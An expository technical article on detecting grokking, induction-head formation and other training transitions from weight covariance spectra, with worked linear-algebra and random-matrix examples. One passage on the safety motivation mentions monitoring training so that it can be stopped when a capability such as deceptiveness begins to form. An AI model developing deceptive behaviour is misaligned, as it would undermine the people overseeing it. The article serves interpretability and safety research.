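# Detecting phase transitions and circuit formation in neural network training from weight statistics

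## Training in stages and the statistics of weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Many of a network's abilities improve steadily as it trains, but others appear in a short burst after a long period of no apparent progress. Researchers have looked for signs of these bursts in the weights, usually with a covariance matrix, which is a table of how quantities vary together. The matrix's eigenvalues (defined below) may shift when the network reorganises. Some researchers also claim that the directions with the largest eigenvalues are the newly formed machinery.

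Training starts from random parameter values. At each step, an algorithm computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some training examples, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Together, these changes are one update. Training a network with a million parameters therefore traces a path through a million-dimensional space. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one step. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting values. Runs that differ only in their seed end up with different weights but often behave in much the same way. Many training setups also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, so that weights that don't help lower the loss move toward zero.

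### Grokking on modular addition

Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to complete tables of such operations from a fraction of the entries. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table as training data, accuracy on the training entries came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out entries barely changed before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. They called this late rise grokking. It typically occurred when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, training and held-out accuracy tended to rise together.

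Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then reverse-engineered one such network, a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Test accuracy rose to near 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The network had learned to add by rotating points on a circle. For a frequency k, it represented the number a as the point with coordinates cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113). The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, with the matching one for sine, let it combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b. Each candidate answer c then got a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which peaks exactly when c is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high, so the network added the scores from five frequencies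 (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). These scores all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues found this structure first, by inspecting the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the matrix that encodes the inputs, and only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable size. Five of those also appeared in later parts of the network. The matrix from the last neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

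A pattern in the weights could exist without affecting the network's output, so they also used ablation, which means removing a component and measuring how performance changes. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

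Once they knew the solution, they could work out when it had formed during training. They tracked the network's loss when it could use only the key frequencies (restricted loss) and its training loss when those frequencies were removed (excluded loss). The network memorised until about epoch 1,400. The Fourier circuit then grew until about epoch 9,400, while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. Only after that did weight decay remove the memorised solution, and test loss dropped. The jump in test accuracy therefore came after the circuit had formed gradually and fairly smoothly over a long period.

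Modular addition is a useful test case because the algorithm is known for some trained networks, but other networks can learn a different one. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms for the task, both with perfect accuracy. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the earlier transformers used three to eight frequencies and notes that changing the training settings can change the circuit. The role of weight decay in grokking also varies between experiments. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation, whereas Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run.

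### Attention heads and the induction circuit

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Attention heads move information between these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates how much a head takes from each token from what information it moves. To set the amounts, the head multiplies the current token's vector by one weight matrix to get a query, and the vectors of the current and earlier tokens by another to get keys. It compares the query with each key and converts the resulting scores into positive shares that sum to one. To move the information, it multiplies the vectors of those same tokens by a third matrix and averages the results, weighted by the shares. It then multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the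 current token's vector. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up.

An induction circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, some lines later, "Ada" again. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", the later head, which is the induction head proper, uses this information to attend to "Lovelace" and raise its probability as the next token.

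Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in a two-layer, attention-only model. They multiplied weight matrices together to measure how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes (a software bug later required a correction to their diagram of these scores). They also fed the model random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places even though ordinary language statistics are no help on such a sequence.

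*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers over the course of training and found a sudden improvement in in-context learning in those with more than one layer. In-context learning is the gain in prediction from having more preceding text, measured here as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In these models the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed none of these changes. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and deeper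 models acquired it earlier.

The ablations are the best evidence. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, for which they had only about 15 checkpoints per run, and they call their evidence for those models correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in models larger than the small attention-only ones. With all induction heads silenced, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences at chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. As a control, silencing equally many randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

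### Variance, covariance and leading directions

Suppose a network with two parameters, a and b, receives the four updates (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), where the first number is the change in a and the second is the change in b. The average change in each parameter is zero. The variance of a is the mean squared distance from that average, (4 + 1 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5, and b has the same variance. Because both averages are zero, the covariance is the mean product of the two changes, (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. It is positive because a and b moved in the same direction in every update. The rows of the covariance matrix are (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5).

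The updates also vary along diagonal directions. Their variance is 4.5 along the diagonal where a and b grow equally, and 0.5 along the diagonal where one grows as the other shrinks. These are the largest and smallest variances in any direction. The two diagonals are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the directions it scales without rotating, and 4.5 and 0.5 are the eigenvalues, the factors it scales them by. The leading eigenvector here accounts for 90% of the total variance. The covariance spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order.

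Singular value decomposition finds the same directions without building the covariance matrix. It takes a table whose rows are the four updates and splits it into pairs of directions, one for the rows and one for the columns, each pair with a strength called a singular value. Here the singular values are √18 and √2, and dividing their squares by the number of updates gives 4.5 and 0.5 again. The results match because the average update is zero. When it isn't, steady drift in one direction produces a large singular value of its own unless the average is subtracted first. Avoiding the covariance matrix makes the method practical, because that matrix has a trillion entries for a million parameters. The table of inner products (multiply entry by entry, then add) among the last ten updates has only a hundred entries, and its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the updates' uncentred covariance,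 up to a constant factor.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect a few directions out of a million to matter. They prove that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters. In their experiments, three dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. They chose this setting to make a proof possible, and the result is not guaranteed to hold for an ordinary language model.

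### Two senses of "phase transition"

Papers on grokking and induction heads routinely use the term "phase transition", which in physics covers changes such as the boiling of water. Physicists describe these changes with a control parameter and an order parameter. The control parameter is an outside condition, such as temperature. The order parameter, such as density, describes the state of the whole system. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises the textbook account, in which the order parameter changes abruptly when the control parameter crosses a threshold.

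The break is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) explains how finite systems round off the singularities. In *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) argue that a large finite system can still count as having a phase transition, in the form of a developing singularity. On either view, identifying a phase transition requires knowing how the curve changes with system size, which a single steep training curve cannot show.

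A steep curve may reflect a more gradual change in the model. Suppose a model must get ten tokens right to earn a point. If its accuracy per token improves from 0.8 to 0.95, its chance of earning the point rises from about 11% to 60%. Hong and Hong recount this objection, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised against claims that large models gain abilities suddenly.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking on modular addition behaves like a physical phase transition as the system grows. They used the modulus as the system size and the fraction of the addition table given as training data as the control parameter. Their order parameter was the logarithm of the ratio of the sum of the five largest eigenvalues to the sum of the rest, taken from the covariance matrix of the network's internal activity on held-out inputs.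 They trained 50 seeds for every combination of modulus and training fraction. The change became steeper as the modulus grew. They also computed a ratio from the spread between seeds, and its curves for different moduli crossed near a common training fraction, about 0.39 on a coarse grid and 0.42 on a finer one. The peak of the fluctuations between seeds kept growing with the modulus, whereas in a smooth crossover it would have levelled off.

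This is decent evidence for a transition in the strict sense, though it comes from one preprint, one small architecture and a comparison with only one simple smooth alternative. Bi and colleagues leave open whether the transition is continuous or a true jump. They also varied the amount of data and measured networks at the end of training, so their boundary is between training setups and doesn't show when a single run starts to generalise. Here, "phase transition" without qualification therefore means only an abrupt change in a network's behaviour or internal structure during training.

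### Why look at the weights

Restricted loss helps only someone who already knows the five frequencies, and a score for induction heads helps only someone who already thought to look for them. A person training a new model does not know which ability will come next and may have no test for it. A statistic computed from the weights would not need such a test. It might also give early warning of a new ability, since the Fourier circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs while the test loss stayed flat. Early warning is still a hope, and Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general theory for predicting when the jump will come.

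The safety motivation comes largely from *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), which proposes to understand a trained network through the history of its transitions. Researchers would detect when the network's structure changes, trace the change to a subset of the weights, and ideally intervene or abort training when a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness begins to form. The programme uses singular learning theory, the source of the local learning coefficient, which is an estimate of a model's effective complexity.

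The researcher John Wentworth put the case more strongly in a comment on the post by Hoogland and colleagues. He argued that observers can extrapolate a network's behaviour while it changes slowly but not through sudden changes, so safety work most needs to catch those changes. Grokking supports this for behaviour, since nobody at epoch 9,000 could have predicted the coming fall in test loss by extrapolating from its earlier values. But the restricted loss was already falling by then, which suggests that extrapolation can work with the right internal quantity.

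Hoogland and colleagues themselves acknowledged that physics has no notion of a phase transition for a single particle, which is what a single training run resembles. But they conjectured that most abrupt changes in training correspond to transitions of the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over parameter settings given the data. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) found transitions in both training and the posterior for a toy model with two hidden dimensions, and proposed a relation between them. The programme could also fail if most important structure forms gradually, or if transitions are so frequent that nobody can sort them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists as one of the programme's questions whether the growth of capabilities can be characterised as phase transitions at all.

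Any statistic of this kind should be checked for whether it marks the transition, changing when the network reorganises and staying steady when it does not, and for whether its leading direction identifies the circuit. A statistic can pass one check and fail the other, as the two-parameter network shows. Suppose the network's output depends only on a − b. The leading eigenvector accounts for 90% of the variance, but moving along it has no effect on the output. The output depends entirely on the direction with the remaining 10%.

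## Which covariance is measured

The two-parameter example used the covariance of a network's updates. Researchers also compute covariances across the neurons of one layer, across checkpoints, across runs with different seeds, and across random samples near one checkpoint. "Weight covariance" could mean any of these, and a large eigenvalue means something different in each. The field has no settled names for them, so the names below describe what varies.

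In the formulas, W is the weight matrix of one layer, θ is the list of all the network's parameters, and a bar marks an average. For a list of numbers v, vvᵀ is the table of products of every pair of its entries.

| Matrix | Formula | What varies | What the average covers | Change it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer covariance | WᵀW/d, where each of the d rows of W holds one neuron's incoming weights | The neuron | All neurons in one layer at one step | The layer becomes sensitive to a few combinations of its inputs |
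| Checkpoint covariance | (1/n) Σ (θₜ − θ̄)(θₜ − θ̄)ᵀ | The time within one run | n checkpoints | The main directions of movement over a long stretch |
| Update covariance | (1/n) Σ δₜδₜᵀ, where δₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ | The most recent steps of one run | The last n updates | A turn in the path, soon after it happens |
| Seed covariance | (1/n) Σ (θₛ − θ̄)(θₛ − θ̄)ᵀ | The run | n seeds at the same step | Runs move apart or come together |
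| Local covariance | (1/n) Σ (θᵢ − θ*)(θᵢ − θ*)ᵀ | A random displacement from the checkpoint θ* | n samples near that checkpoint | The loss becomes flatter or steeper in some directions |

### What a large eigenvalue means in each

The layer covariance can be computed from a single checkpoint. A large eigenvalue means the layer's neurons together have strong weights along one combination of inputs. Some researchers use WWᵀ instead, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues apart from scale, but its eigenvectors are combinations of neurons rather than inputs. At the start of training, the weights are random and the eigenvalues fill a range that random-matrix theory predicts. An eigenvalue that later leaves this range is a sign that training has added structure.

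That structure may have little to do with the task. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that when a network is trained on Gaussian inputs with random labels, the covariance of its first-layer weights ends up with the same eigenvectors as the covariance of the inputs. Experiments on images showed the same alignment with both random and real labels. A network that can only memorise its labels therefore still has structured leading eigenvectors, which come from the images.

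The checkpoint covariance describes how the parameters' position varies over the whole run, while the covariance of recent updates describes the directions in which they are currently moving. Suppose the parameters move 1,000 unit steps east and then ten steps north. North accounts for less than 0.001% of the variance across all the checkpoints, but for all of the movement in the last ten updates. The update covariance is therefore better suited to detecting a transition as it happens. A dominant direction in the checkpoint covariance is weak evidence of learning, because a long random walk also has most of its variance in a few components, as *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* proves.

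In the local covariance, a large eigenvalue usually belongs to a direction that has little effect on the loss. Suppose the loss near a checkpoint is ½(100a² + b²), and a sampler visits points with a probability density proportional to exp(−loss). The variance is then 1/100 along a and 1 along b, so the leading eigenvector points along b, where the loss rises more slowly. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar pattern for the random jitter of training near a minimum. In one limit, the variance along a direction falls with the square of the loss's curvature in that direction, though they call this part of their analysis schematic.

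### Ten updates need only a ten-by-ten table

For a network with 100 million parameters, the update covariance would take 40 million gigabytes to store at four bytes per entry. Researchers therefore use the table of inner products between updates instead.

The small Gram matrix is enough because its nonzero eigenvalues and their eigenvectors determine those of the large matrix. If the updates are the rows of a matrix X, then, apart from the factor 1/n, the large matrix is XᵀX and the Gram matrix is XXᵀ. If u is a unit eigenvector of the Gram matrix with nonzero eigenvalue λ, then XXᵀu = λu. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu), so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue. Its squared length is uᵀXXᵀu = λ, so dividing it by √λ gives a unit vector. The same argument works in reverse, so the large matrix has no other nonzero eigenvalues.

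For two updates of three parameters, (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2), the inner product of each update with itself is 9, and their inner product with each other is 8. The Gram matrix therefore has rows (9, 8) and (8, 9), and its eigenvalues are 17 and 1. Its leading eigenvector gives the two updates equal weight, so the matching direction in parameter space is that of their sum, (3, 3, 4). The three-by-three matrix, which is the sum of the updates' outer products, has rows (5, 4, 6), (4, 5, 6) and (6, 6, 8). Multiplying it by (3, 3, 4) gives (51, 51, 68), which is 17 times (3, 3, 4). Its remaining eigenvalues are 1 and 0.

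In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) applies this method to a sliding window of about 10 to 30 updates. The table is recomputed as the window moves, and is called a rolling-window Gram matrix. Every direction it yields is a weighted sum of the updates in the window. Ten updates can therefore give at most ten directions out of 100 million, and a circuit that formed before the window began will appear only if the network is still changing it. The weights in u show roughly when each direction was active, because they measure how much each update contributed to it.

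An informal early experiment of this kind, *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, applied singular value decomposition to the updates of a small digit classifier. It raised the possibility that some singular vectors correspond to changes in capability, but this was one of several interpretations, and the decomposition alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

### Leaving out the subtraction of the mean

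Xu doesn't subtract the mean update, so the update covariance has no bar in the table. The uncentred matrix equals the centred one plus mmᵀ, where m is the mean update.

In the three-parameter example, the mean update is (1.5, 1.5, 2), which points in the same direction as the leading eigenvector. This component accounts for 17/18 of the total, or 94%. Subtracting the mean leaves the deviations (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), so the only remaining direction is (1, −1, 0)/√2. The first component was the drift of the parameters over the window, and centring removes it. With more updates the match is seldom exact, but the first component still lies close to the direction of the mean if the mean is large compared with the spread.

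For updates, keeping the mean can be the right choice. If a network builds a circuit by moving steadily in one direction, that movement is the mean, and centring would remove what the researcher is looking for. This reason doesn't apply to checkpoints. Their mean is the network's average position, measured from a network whose parameters are all zero, and it includes the random starting values. If the average position is 100 units from zero and the checkpoints lie 10 units from that average, the mean supplies 99% of the uncentred total. The first component then mostly reflects the average position and contains almost no information about how the network changed during training.

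Centring doesn't require the large matrix either. It only requires subtracting from each entry of the Gram matrix its row average and its column average, then adding back the average of the whole matrix. In the example, this gives rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with eigenvalues 1 and 0. Centring always removes one direction, so n checkpoints yield at most n − 1 directions.

For the seed covariance, centring also removes anything that all runs share, because it is part of the mean. If every run built the same circuit with the same weights, that circuit would contribute nothing to the covariance, however important it was. The leading eigenvectors show where runs differ, for example because the runs have settled on different solutions.

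### Why runs with different seeds are hard to compare

Runs may also differ because the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged.

Two training runs of a network with one input x, two hidden units and the output max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) might end with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both compute max(0, x). The mean of the weights is (½, ½) and the deviations are (½, −½) and (−½, ½), so the covariance matrix has rows (¼, −¼) and (−¼, ¼). Its only nonzero eigenvalue is ½, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. The runs differ along this direction only because their units are labelled differently. The output is the same everywhere on the line between the two weight vectors, for example at (0.7, 0.3).

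A layer with 128 units has more than 10²¹⁵ possible orderings, and training more seeds doesn't make any of them more likely than the others. As Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, neither the random starting values nor the training algorithm favours any position in a layer, so the neurons stay statistically interchangeable. With enough seeds, every unit's weight therefore has the same variance a, and every pair of units has the same covariance b. For n units with one weight each, the covariance matrix has the eigenvalue a + (n − 1)b for the direction in which all weights grow together, and a − b for every direction that leaves their sum unchanged. Because the latter n − 1 directions share an eigenvalue, none of them can single out a group of units as a circuit. With only a few seeds, their estimated eigenvalues differ, but only by chance.

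Attention heads in the same layer of a transformer are interchangeable too, because the layer sums their outputs. Runs can also learn different solutions. If two networks learn modular addition with different frequencies, no reordering will make their weights match.

### Aligning the units first

One remedy is to match the units before computing anything. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) illustrates this with two small networks that have learned the same three features in different orders. One algorithm pairs the units that do the same job. Another then reorders the weights into and out of each unit in the same way, which preserves each network's function.

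In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) describes each hidden unit by its incoming and outgoing weights and aligns ten seeds with a common average network using Hungarian matching, which finds the best one-to-one pairing. Guan then runs a principal component analysis, which finds the leading eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, on the aligned weights of all the networks together. This covariance is close to a seed covariance, but Guan was looking for periods in a changing stream of data, such as Reddit posts from 2013 to 2018, and trained separate networks on successive slices of it. The analysis compares networks at the end of training and doesn't follow any of them through a transition.

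Matching units may also work poorly early in training, before the important weights have grown. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) computed matchings from checkpoints at different epochs and found that the lowest layers align sooner than the higher ones. Deleting the smallest weights didn't affect the matching, but deleting weights at random made it worse, which suggests that it relied mainly on large weights. If the early matching is poor, the variance between runs could later fall simply because the matching has started to work, which would look much like a transition on a plot.

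Starting the runs from a common checkpoint avoids some of this. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains one network for a few epochs, makes two copies, and continues training them with different random choices, such as the order of the examples. The copies start with the same units, so the unit labels should remain comparable while the copies stay similar. But the differences between the copies come only from randomness after the split, and the original network may already have settled on one solution by then.

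### Comparing quantities that ignore the labels

The other remedy is to choose a quantity that doesn't depend on the order of the units, such as WᵀW, which is a sum over units. In the two-unit example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1² + 0² = 1.

This works fully for the first layer, whose inputs are the same in every run. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's hidden units, so the rows and columns of its WᵀW follow the arbitrary order of those units. Reordering the units changes the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues, so researchers can still compare the eigenvalues across seeds.

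*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) makes this kind of comparison with 100 student networks that each learned to imitate a teacher network. It tracks the 16 eigenvalues of one layer in each student. The eigenvalues moved toward the teacher's under suitable training settings, spread out when training had large random fluctuations, and moved slowly without ever converging when the starting weights were large. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) compares seeds using even simpler statistics, such as the mean and variance of the weights. Statistics like these may mark a transition, but they can't identify a circuit because they contain no information about which weights are involved.

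### Layer covariances that agree across seeds

Guth and colleagues found a way to compare the eigenvectors as well. In their rainbow model, each neuron's incoming weights are drawn at random from a distribution specific to the layer. Two runs therefore contain different neurons that no reordering can match one to one, but the distributions should still agree. In the Gaussian version of the model, the layer covariance completely specifies the distribution.

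To align two runs, Guth and colleagues give both networks the same images and find the rotation that best matches one network's activity in a layer to the other's. They then apply this rotation to the covariance of the next layer, which takes that activity as its input. Averaging the covariances without this step would mix matrices written in different coordinates.

Guth and colleagues tested the idea on scattering networks, image classifiers that use fixed spatial filters and learn only how to combine the filters' outputs. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In networks with three hidden layers, the aligned covariances from different seeds shared their leading eigenvectors, while the rest of the spectrum looked like a remnant of the random starting weights. In a layer of width 128, keeping only about 30 leading dimensions preserved the classification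 accuracy. Averaging over more networks didn't appreciably change this result, so even a single run contained the shared directions. As the networks got wider, their covariances approached those of a much wider reference network.

Guth and colleagues ran a more demanding test that discards the trained weights altogether. They estimated the covariance of each layer in a network with seven hidden layers, then drew new random weights with the same covariances, one layer at a time, realigning each layer with the new layers before it. At the largest width, the trained network classified 92% of test images correctly and the resampled one 85%, or 89% after they retrained its final classifier. Most of the learned information in these networks therefore lies in the covariances, and the individual neurons are largely replaceable.

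The scores alone don't prove that a network needs learned covariances to perform this well. Most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83%, but Guth and colleagues also cite one that reaches 90%. The resampled networks did worse at smaller widths, and the Gaussian model failed on the larger ImageNet dataset at the widths people use in practice. The Gaussian model also relies on the fixed filters.

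Guth and colleagues closely approximated the leading directions of each layer's covariance from the principal components of the layer's input activity, without using any labels for that layer. The approximation was best in the early layers. As in the experiments with random labels, much of a layer's covariance reflects the structure of its input, so covariances from different seeds are similar partly because the networks were trained on the same data.

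The rainbow model describes trained networks and doesn't explain transitions. Guth and colleagues also followed the weights of one seven-layer network during training, using the eigenvectors of its final covariance as axes. The variance grew first along the leading axes, while the neurons kept nearly the same positions relative to one another as at the start. Because the axes are known only once training ends, this analysis can explain a change in retrospect but can't predict one.

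### Detecting a transition across seeds

No published study appears to have detected a training transition from the covariance of raw parameters across seeds. Bi and colleagues ran similar experiments with fifty seeds, but they measured the covariance of each network's internal activity at the end of training.

Park and colleagues trained linear student networks to imitate a teacher whose weight matrix contains a single direction to learn. After one update, they computed the leading eigenvector of WWᵀ for each seed and averaged the absolute overlap between pairs of seeds. An overlap of 1 means the same direction, and two random directions in their 100-dimensional setting would average about 0.08. The eigenvectors from different seeds were unrelated below a critical step size, but above it they increasingly pointed the same way, toward the teacher's direction. Detecting this change doesn't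 require knowing the teacher's direction. The researchers' theory predicts that the same change comes later in training for smaller steps.

Hidden-unit labels are not a problem here because each row of W corresponds to a particular output of the task. The measure also compares one layer covariance from each seed, so it measures what the runs have in common. A seed covariance would remove this shared structure when it subtracts the mean.

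Anyone who tried the raw version would also have to decide which checkpoints to compare. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reran ten grokking setups with five seeds each. In a typical setup, the standard deviation of the grokking time was 8% of its mean, and in the most variable one it was 18%. If runs grok at around step 10,000, a spread of 8% is 800 steps, so at that step some runs will have generalised and others won't. The leading eigenvector might then point from the runs that haven't generalised to those that have. That could help locate the new circuit, but the peak in variance would partly measure how far apart in time the runs grokked.

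Some runs near the boundary of grokking may never grok. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that, in a model with 12,000 parameters, tiny rounding differences from the order in which the computer adds numbers determined whether the model grokked for a sixth of the seeds. Timing may be more consistent in language models. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pre-training runs, divided training into states using parameter statistics and found that models of the same size mostly changed state at around the same step, apart from a few outlier seeds. Where the timing varies, researchers could align runs by when test accuracy rises instead of by step, but this would require the behavioural test that the weight statistic was meant to replace.

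## Eigenvalues that leave the random bulk of a weight matrix

The eigenvalues of the layer covariance can be compared with the range that random weights would produce, called the bulk. An eigenvalue outside the bulk is an outlier.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose a layer has 256 inputs and 1,024 neurons, so W has 1,024 rows and 256 columns, and every weight is drawn independently at random with mean zero and variance 1/1024. (With this variance, WᵀW is already on the scale of a covariance and needs no further division.) For any direction picked in advance, the variance of the weights along it is close to 1. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are still far from equal, because the eigenvectors depend on the particular weights. The leading eigenvector is the direction with the largest variance, and with 256 dimensions and only four times as many neurons, some directions have variance well above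 1 by chance.

Let c be the ratio of columns to rows. The Marchenko-Pastur law says that as the matrix grows with c fixed, the eigenvalues fill the interval from a = (1 − √c)² to b = (1 + √c)², with density √((b − x)(x − a))/(2πcx) at x. Here c is 0.25, so the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25. The largest eigenvalue is nine times the smallest, even though the matrix has no structure. With 16 inputs, the bulk would run from 0.77 to 1.27.

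The law holds for Gaussian and non-Gaussian weights alike, provided the entries are independent, have mean zero and the same finite variance, and don't include too many extreme values. In a matrix of finite size, the largest eigenvalue also scatters around the edge, by a few hundredths in this example, following the Tracy-Widom distribution. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) therefore uses the edge plus this scatter as its benchmark, and treats only eigenvalues clearly beyond it as structure. It also notes that the eigenvectors of a random matrix look random, spread over all the coordinates instead of concentrated in a few.

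### A signal must pass a threshold

The simplest structure that training could add is a rank-one matrix, θuvᵀ, where u is a unit vector over the neurons, v is a unit vector over the inputs, and θ is the strength of the signal. The neurons all become sensitive to the same combination of inputs, given by v, to degrees set by u.

*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves that in large matrices, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk until the signal strength θ exceeds c^(1/4), and then moves to (1 + θ²)(c + θ²)/θ². This is called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition, after the three mathematicians who described it in 2005.

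The leading eigenvector changes at the same threshold. Its squared overlap with v (the square of the inner product of the two unit vectors) is zero below the threshold and 1 − c(1 + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + c)) above it. For the matching vector over the neurons, the squared overlap with u is 1 − (c + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + 1)). In the 1,024 by 256 layer, the threshold is 0.71 and the formulas give these values:

| Signal strength θ | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap with the input pattern v | Squared overlap with the neuron pattern u |
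|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.26 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 5.31 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 10.28 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A signal of strength 1 supplies only 0.4% of the sum of the squared weights, and its typical entry is 1/512, compared with 1/32 for the noise. It is too small to see in individual weights, but it produces an eigenvalue well outside the bulk.

The eigenvector is much less reliable. A squared overlap of 0.6 puts it about 39 degrees away from the true input pattern v, and the estimated neuron pattern is about 52 degrees off. This happens because the variance along v is only about 2, with 1 from the noise and 1 from the signal, while the noise alone reaches 2.25 in another direction. The leading eigenvector reaches a variance of 2.5 by tilting away from v toward directions where the noise happens to be large. A pattern can therefore be detected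 before it can be identified accurately, and someone who reads a circuit off an eigenvector whose eigenvalue has only just left the bulk will be reading mostly noise.

The formulas describe infinitely large matrices, but they work well at modest sizes. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, added signals of strength 3 and 2 to random matrices and averaged the results over 100 draws. Even for 100 by 200 matrices, the measured overlaps differed from the theoretical estimates by only 0.001. But both signals were far above the threshold, so the experiment doesn't test the formulas near the edge, where they matter most for detecting a transition early.

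The threshold also depends on the shape of the matrix. For a window of ten updates to 100 million parameters, c is 10⁻⁷ and the threshold drops to 0.02. Almost any shared movement would exceed it, so the test would be uninformative.

### An eigenvalue that emerges during training

In the example, someone simply added the signal. Park and colleagues worked out when it would appear as a network learns, using the linear teacher and student already mentioned. The teacher's weight matrix is W* = uvᵀ, a signal of strength 1. The student's starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ²/D, where D is the number of inputs. With unlimited random training data, the gradient of the squared error is simply the difference between the two matrices, so each update moves the student a fixed fraction ε of the way to the teacher:

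W_new = (1 − ε)W + εW*.

The fraction ε is the step size. After t updates, the student's weights are (1 − ε)ᵗ times the starting weights plus 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ times the teacher's. The bulk therefore shrinks while the signal grows. The signal becomes visible when its strength relative to the remaining noise, [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ]/[(1 − ε)ᵗσ], reaches the BBP threshold r^(1/4), where r is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. Solving for t gives the critical time:

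t_c = −ln(1 + r^(1/4)σ)/ln(1 − ε).

With half as many outputs as inputs and σ = 1, the eigenvalue appears after about 2 updates for a step size of 0.25, 6 for 0.1, and 61 for 0.01. At the smallest step size, the squared overlap between the leading eigenvector and the teacher's output pattern u is only 0.01 at update 61. It reaches 0.36 at update 70 and 0.81 at update 100, so the eigenvector becomes accurate well after the eigenvalue appears.

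Park and colleagues' formulas for a general signal also give 2.5 and 0.6 for the earlier example. The only change is that θ² is 1.25 instead of 1, because their signal strength includes the noise that already lies along the signal.

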